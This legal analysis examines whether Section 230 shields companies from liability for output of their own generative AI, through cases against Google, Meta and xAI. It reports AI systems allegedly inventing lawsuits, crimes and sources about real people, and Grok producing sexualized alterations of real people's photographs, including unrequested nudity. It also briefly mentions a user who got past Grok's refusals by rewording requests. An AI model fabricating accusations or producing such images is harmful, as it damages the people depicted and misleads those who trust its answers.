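LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric, alleges that Google distorted its sources. The state's attorney general had never sued the company, but according to the complaint filed with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees discovered in September 2024 that Google was telling the public that such a lawsuit was under way. The Overview described a suit over deceptive sales practices, including misleading customers about savings and tricking them into contracts with hidden fees, and attributed all this to "recent news reports."

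The Overview cited four pages. Two of them, a 2022 announcement by the attorney general and a radio station's story about it, described a real lawsuit over solar sales but did not mention Wolf River. The others were a *Star Tribune* article about hidden solar fees and a customer's review on Angie's List, and Wolf River says neither reported a lawsuit against it. The Overview's accusations closely resemble the attorney general's allegations against the other solar firms, and Google's system seems to have attached true reports about those firms to Wolf River. If the complaint is right, the system combined unrelated material into a false sentence, whereas the software in *O'Kroley* displayed two unrelated cases next to each other.

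The complaint also covers autocomplete. When people typed the company's name, Google suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit." *Obado* would help Google with these suggestions, which Google says reflect real searches, but not with the Overview that appeared when someone chose that suggestion. The Overview said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River "along with other solar companies."

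Google has a much stronger claim to protection for other parts of the same Overview. The Overview mentioned complaints about roof damage, and a reviewer on Angie's List had written that Wolf River damaged a newly installed roof. If that review was false, the reviewer provided the falsehood. A court would have to apply Section 230 to each statement separately, and might protect Google for the statement about roof damage but not for the one about the lawsuit.

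One of the company's exhibits could help Google. A page of search results from March 2025 includes a Reddit comment saying the company is "also being sued by the MN attorney general" over deceptive contracts. If the comment came first and Google's system drew on it, Google could point to a human source for the central accusation, but it would then have to explain why the Overview credited news reports and cited four other pages. If the commenter got the claim from Google, the comment would be evidence of harm to the company.

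Google answered Wolf River Electric's complaint on 22 April 2025. Its defences included the First Amendment, Wolf River's alleged failure to limit its own losses, and Section 230, which OpenAI and Character.AI had left out of their defences. Google gave Section 230 only one sentence. That preserves the defence, but Google did not say whether it would rely on the cited pages, the training data or something else.

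No court had ruled on that defence when the case returned to Minnesota's state courts on 9 January 2026. Google had moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that it had missed the 30-day deadline for doing so, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The 30 days began in March 2025, when Google received a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses.

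Google may need Section 230 more than OpenAI did in *Walters*. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it would not face the higher burden of proof that Walters did. Wolf River also says it lost business, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled after reading about the supposed lawsuit.

### Keene v. Google and the effect of complaints

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports on another case about Overviews. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia," when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Google argued that Overviews are not statements of fact because they are starting points for research and carry a warning about mistakes. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed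 in September 2026.

Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that new false statements kept appearing until late September 2026. His complaints could be important evidence, because as a public figure he has to prove Google was at least reckless about the truth. In *O'Kroley*, Google also left the result up after a complaint, but Section 230 protected it whether or not it knew about the problem. Treating Overviews as snippets would therefore protect Google even if it ignored accurate warnings about an invented crime.

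Courts outside the United States do not apply Section 230, but they face the same comparison between AI answers and search results. Two Munich publishing companies sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly linked them to fraudulent schemes, and a German court held Google responsible, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. Google said it would appeal, as Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling*.

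### Starbuck v. Google

Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist. He alleges that its chatbots, Bard, Gemini and Gemma, generated false claims that he committed sexual assault, took part in the January 6 Capitol riot and shot a man in the leg. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. Google had made three arguments, all from defamation law: that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, that he had not shown that anyone else received the statements, and that he had not shown actual malice. Public figures must prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

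Adams rejected all three under Delaware's lenient standard, which lets a claim proceed if the plaintiff could possibly prove it. According to Starbuck, one of the chatbots stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not rely on that statement while calling the chatbot a habitual liar. Adams replied that the figure might be right and left the matter for discovery. He did not have to decide who provided the chatbots' words, and Google conceded, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

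Krista Baughman represented Starbuck at the hearing. A month earlier, Baughman (2026) had argued in *Defamation by chatbot*, an article for the legal newspaper *Daily Journal*, that Section 230 does not protect generative AI at all. She contrasted the Overview about Wolf River with traditional search features, which show links and excerpts from the sites that first published the content. She added that readers are likely to trust an accusation that appears under Google's name.

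Baughman is an advocate with a client in a similar dispute, and some of her claims are too broad. She wrote that Wolf River's Overview allegedly made assertions that "existed nowhere on the internet," which the Reddit comment puts in doubt. Her contrast with excerpts is sound when an Overview invents a lawsuit, but it does not address an Overview that accurately condenses a false article. Her argument about subsection (c)(2) is stronger. That separate part of Section 230 protects companies when they remove objectionable material in good faith. An AI company might try to rely on it because its filters block some harmful answers, but Baughman points out that the subsection is premised on the company moderating someone else's content.

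Google may have taken different approaches in the two cases because the facts differ. The Overviews about Wolf River cited real web pages, so Google can at least point to someone else as the source of the information. Starbuck alleges that the chatbots made up their sources as well as their accusations. If so, the cited articles have no authors who could have provided the information.

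## User prompts, Meta's AI-written advertisements and Grok's images

When a chatbot invents both an accusation and its sources, the company has no outside author to name, but it can still point to the user who typed the question. Users can be information content providers because they are persons, and their prompts are information they provide. Miers argued in her 2023 essay that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that the service does not encourage unlawful requests. She compared it with the open comment box on Roommates.com. She preferred this argument to the one based on training data because, as she wrote in the comments on Techdirt, "the content creation rests with the user that provides the query."

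### The user as information content provider

The argument for immunity is strongest when the user supplies the unlawful part. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to write a review falsely accusing a named locksmith of stealing her watch. She chose the target and invented the theft, while the chatbot supplied the wording. Under the material contribution test, the company can argue that it added nothing to what makes the review defamatory. Volokh's objection that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue doesn't apply here, because the locksmith can sue the user.

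The vaguer the prompt, the less the user contributes to the output. A user who requests a scathing review of a locksmith has asked for hostility, but the model supplies the accusation of theft. If she asks only whether the locksmith is honest, she has supplied little more than his name. Miers is right that ChatGPT would have written nothing without her, but that shows only that she started the process. One of Miers's readers observed that people commenting on an article are also responding to a prompt, and nobody holds the article's author responsible for what they write.

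Another reader compared chatbots with cars. A driver who deliberately floors the accelerator is to blame for the crash, but if the pedal sticks, the manufacturer is. By this reasoning, someone who requests a fake photograph of a real person is responsible for it, while a chatbot that falsely says, without being asked, that someone pleaded guilty has malfunctioned. The comparison fits the ordinary sense of blame well, but protection under Section 230 does not depend on who was most to blame.

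Miers left open the case of an AI that acts "entirely on its own, absent any human prompting," writing "who knows." The reader she was answering then asked who the creator would be if a model's output became its next prompt. AI agents work roughly this way, since a user sets a goal and the system then takes many steps towards it. If an agent asked to recover a debt emails the debtor's employer and accuses the debtor of fraud, the user may never have thought of the accusation.

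### Why a co-creator is not enough

Even a detailed prompt shows only that the user is an information content provider. The company can be one too, because Section 230's definition covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing information, as Roommates.com was for the drop-down answers its subscribers chose.

The company's best reply is that it made no material contribution. But courts developed that test mainly to decide what counts as "development," and the statute also uses the word "creation." A judge who read "creation" literally could hold that a model that writes a review has partly created it, even if the user supplied every fact. The user-as-creator argument therefore depends on courts applying the same test to both words.

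Eric Goldman suggested a hybrid status for the model and the user in his essay *Generative AI Is Doomed*. This describes most outputs better than naming either one as the sole author, but the present statute has no intermediate category. It treats a company that is responsible "in part" for content as a provider of that content, so hybrid status would help the company only if Congress or the courts attached some protection to it.

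### Forrest, Bouck and Suddeth

Courts have had their first real opportunity to consider these points in cases about advertising. In these cases, the user is an advertiser, the prompt is a draft advertisement, and the output is the version that Facebook or Instagram displays. Meta, which owns both platforms, offers advertisers a tool called Advantage+ Creative that can generate text and images from their message.

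The precedent is *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision of the federal trial court for Northern California. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a judge in the same court later read *Forrest* as accepting that Meta could lose Section 230 protection by optimizing an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement.

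The same judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled on two more cases on 24 March 2026. Both concerned pump-and-dump schemes, in which criminals promote a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded to buy. Meta asked him to dismiss both cases under Section 230, and he reached opposite results.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false statements that drew them into the scam. An advertiser might tell Advantage+ Creative that he wanted to promise astronomical weekly returns, and the tool would produce advertisements that added its own wording to his. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced the added wording without the scammers' input, but he concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

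This directly answers the user-as-creator argument. The scammers prompted the tool, wanted false advertisements and were plainly information content providers, but that did not protect Meta for words that its own system had allegedly added.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. The scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and to claim falsely that they endorsed the investments. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims because Meta had supplied content-neutral tools for spreading other people's fraud. He thought those tools might well have helped the fraud succeed, but he did not think they had contributed to its illegality.

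On his blog, Goldman offered one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 does not protect new material that a model generates but may protect text that it copies verbatim from its index or from the user. This narrow exception would cover an accusation that a user dictates and the chatbot repeats word for word, but would leave open what happens when the chatbot rephrases it.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed *Bouck*, stress that Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' account was true and made no findings of fact. They also explain that a platform that merely assists false advertising is liable under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, only if it knew what was happening, which is difficult to prove. If a platform such as Meta counts as the advertisement's creator, a plaintiff may need to show only that the platform's tool generated the advertisement.

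Less than three months after the plaintiffs' success, on 11 June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars certain securities-fraud class actions under state law. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the Act barred the suit because it concerned Meta's own misrepresentations in connection with a stock purchase. If those statements had not mattered to the purchase, the claims failed anyway. In July another judge of the same court followed his ruling in two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*.

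The dismissal left Seeborg's reading of Section 230 intact, but nobody will now test the allegations in that case. The obstacle applies only to securities, so someone who bought a worthless diet pill after seeing an AI-written advertisement would not face it.

### One scam advertisement

Suppose a scammer types, "Free WhatsApp group for stock tips. Members make 30% a week." Meta's tool returns, "Don't miss out! Members make 30% a week, guaranteed. Our licensed analysts share their picks in a free WhatsApp group." The members' profits and the analysts are both made up.

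| Words | Who supplied them | What they do | Meta's Section 230 argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Members make 30% a week" | Scammer | Make the central false claim | Strong |
| "free WhatsApp group" | Scammer | Lead readers to the scammer | Strong |
| "guaranteed" | Tool | Turn a boast into a promise | Weak |
| "Our licensed analysts" | Tool | Add a new false claim | Very weak |
| "Don't miss out!" | Tool | Add urgency but no factual claim | Uncertain |

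The slogan is the hardest part to classify because it makes the fraud more effective without making it more false. Under *Suddeth*, helping a scam reach people is not enough to lose protection, but Meta's tools in that case wrote nothing. *Forrest*, as Seeborg described it, treated changes meant to increase engagement as enough to lose protection. A slogan that the tool wrote for that purpose looks closer to *Forrest*.

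Judge Seeborg did not have to decide which statements in the advertisements came from the advertisers and which came from Meta's tool, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had generated at least some of the falsehoods. Deciding that would require a record of what each advertiser typed and what the tool returned. Meta would have that record, but the victims see only the finished advertisement. A plaintiff can therefore plausibly allege that the tool wrote the false part, and Meta may be unable to disprove it until discovery. So the argument that the user created the content may not end a case early, even where it is right.

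### Grok's altered images of real people

Grok's users often asked for the very thing that made the output unlawful. In December 2025, xAI let all users of the social network X tag the chatbot under someone's photograph and ask for a change. Grok then made the altered image and posted it publicly from its own account. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in California in January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The complaint cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized and a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate of just over three million.

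KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that one plaintiff posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered and published it. She had supplied the original photograph and another user had supplied the instruction, but Grok had made the picture she was suing over.

In a separate suit, the writer Ashley St. Clair argued in her complaint that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." xAI could answer that a person who requests a specific alteration is its author, just as someone using a photo editor is. This argument is stronger than any OpenAI could have made on this point in *Walters*, because the user there never asked for an accusation of embezzlement. But the instruction to alter a photograph is only a few words of text, and Grok makes the realistic picture that injures the person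 shown. Someone using an ordinary photo editor has to do much more of the work of making that picture.

The plaintiffs also allege that xAI did more than respond to users' prompts. It offered a "spicy" mode that, according to the complaint, almost always produced nudity even when users had not requested it. A reporter who tried the mode in August 2025 got nudity without asking for it. The complaint also quotes xAI's standing instructions to Grok, which included the line that unless otherwise specified "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content." In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Masnick recalled that Musk had encouraged and promoted the trend.

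These allegations matter even if a court accepts in principle that the user is the creator. Nudity that no user requested cannot have come from the prompt. A labelled mode for sexual content also resembles the drop-down menus on Roommates.com more than its blank text box. Miers's own essay relied on the absence of any encouragement.

The plaintiffs' theory does not depend on public posting. Another member of the group alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood images of her, and those images never appeared on X. In her case, xAI would have no hosting role to defend, so the dispute would be solely about who made the images.

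### xAI's suit against a user

xAI set out its own view of responsibility in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man in a Texas federal court for breaching its terms of service. It accused him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

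xAI alleges that the man opened accounts under false identities and that Grok refused his requests. He then kept rewording them until he got around its safeguards. The company also says that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026.

If this account is accurate, the man bears heavy responsibility, and his case is close to the situation in which Miers now finds it hard to justify holding a developer liable. But that does not mean he alone created the images. xAI can win a contract claim by proving that he broke its rules, without proving who provided the content under Section 230. The refusals also weaken xAI's position, because they show that the system, unlike a blank text box, assessed each request and eventually carried one out. The case also has little bearing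 on the users who, according to the California plaintiffs, needed no trick.

### Whether xAI has pleaded Section 230

xAI's reported motions in the California class action concern other matters. It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, to pause it during related criminal proceedings, and to reverse an order letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. Pitts kept the pseudonyms, and in September he declined to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. None of this required him to decide who created the images.

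In April 2025, Elon Musk's X asked a federal judge to hold that Section 230 overrode a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, as The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) reported. X made this argument as a host of other people's posts, which is a far more conventional use of the statute than defending a picture that Grok generated.

Other plaintiffs have tried claims that depend less on authorship. St. Clair called Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed." Baltimore sued under consumer protection law in March 2026. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that two Democratic attorneys general sued on 23 November, arguing that Musk's businesses had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot. Like the product claim in *Garcia*, these claims might succeed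 without a ruling on who provided the images.

### X.AI v. Ellison

The best statement of the argument that the user is the creator came from xAI's opponent in a Minnesota lawsuit. A state law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids companies from letting users alter a photograph of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate part that the original did not. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in late July, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment.

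In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Ellison's lawyers replied that xAI had no speech of its own to protect. They pointed to xAI's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create," and argued that the image tool only helps users create content. They also quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a Section 230 case, for the idea that tools for other people's content are not themselves content. Seeborg had cited the same case when he protected Meta in *Suddeth*.

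xAI could quote these passages in a Section 230 dispute, but the same brief contains an answer to them. Minnesota also argued that the technology works so automatically that a human's "technical, artistic, and expressive contributions are irrelevant." Its law makes an exception where a human creator applies substantial skill and judgment, for instance by editing a picture in Photoshop. So the state treated users as the only speakers when it disputed xAI's free-speech rights, and as people contributing almost nothing when it defended the ban. The second description is the more damaging one under a statute that asks whether a company created something "in part."

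xAI was careful too. It argued that the law restricted too much speech overall, and said that it therefore did not have to prove that it was speaking itself. Whether or not it planned this, the approach leaves xAI free to argue later that the images belong to its users. The state's brief goes through xAI's arguments in detail without answering one based on Section 230, which suggests that xAI's motion did not make one.

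No court has endorsed either side's account. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and because the public interest favoured the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

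### The rulings so far

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have held that Section 230 protects a company for content that its own AI model generated. The closest favourable decision is *Ryan v. X Corp.*, from December 2024, which the law firm Crowell & Moring discusses. The court held that X did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content, and found no authority for denying Section 230 to platforms that use AI. But X's system moderated users' posts rather than generating them.

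*Bouck*, backed by *Forrest*, supports the other side. Both are trial-court rulings on allegations, and other courts need not follow them. The defendants in *Walters*, *Garcia* and *Starbuck* made no Section 230 argument for the courts to rule on, and the court has not yet ruled on Google's defence against Wolf River Electric. Two lawyers at the firm Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote in July 2026 that courts were becoming more reluctant to apply the statute in generative AI cases, at least on motions to dismiss.

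In *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, written when the controversy began, Swift (2026) thought the controversy was far from certain to force a ruling on whether a model is a creator or a host, and eleven months later it had not done so. If xAI raises Section 230 in the California class action, Judge Pitts, who also wrote the ruling in *Forrest*, will decide the issue.
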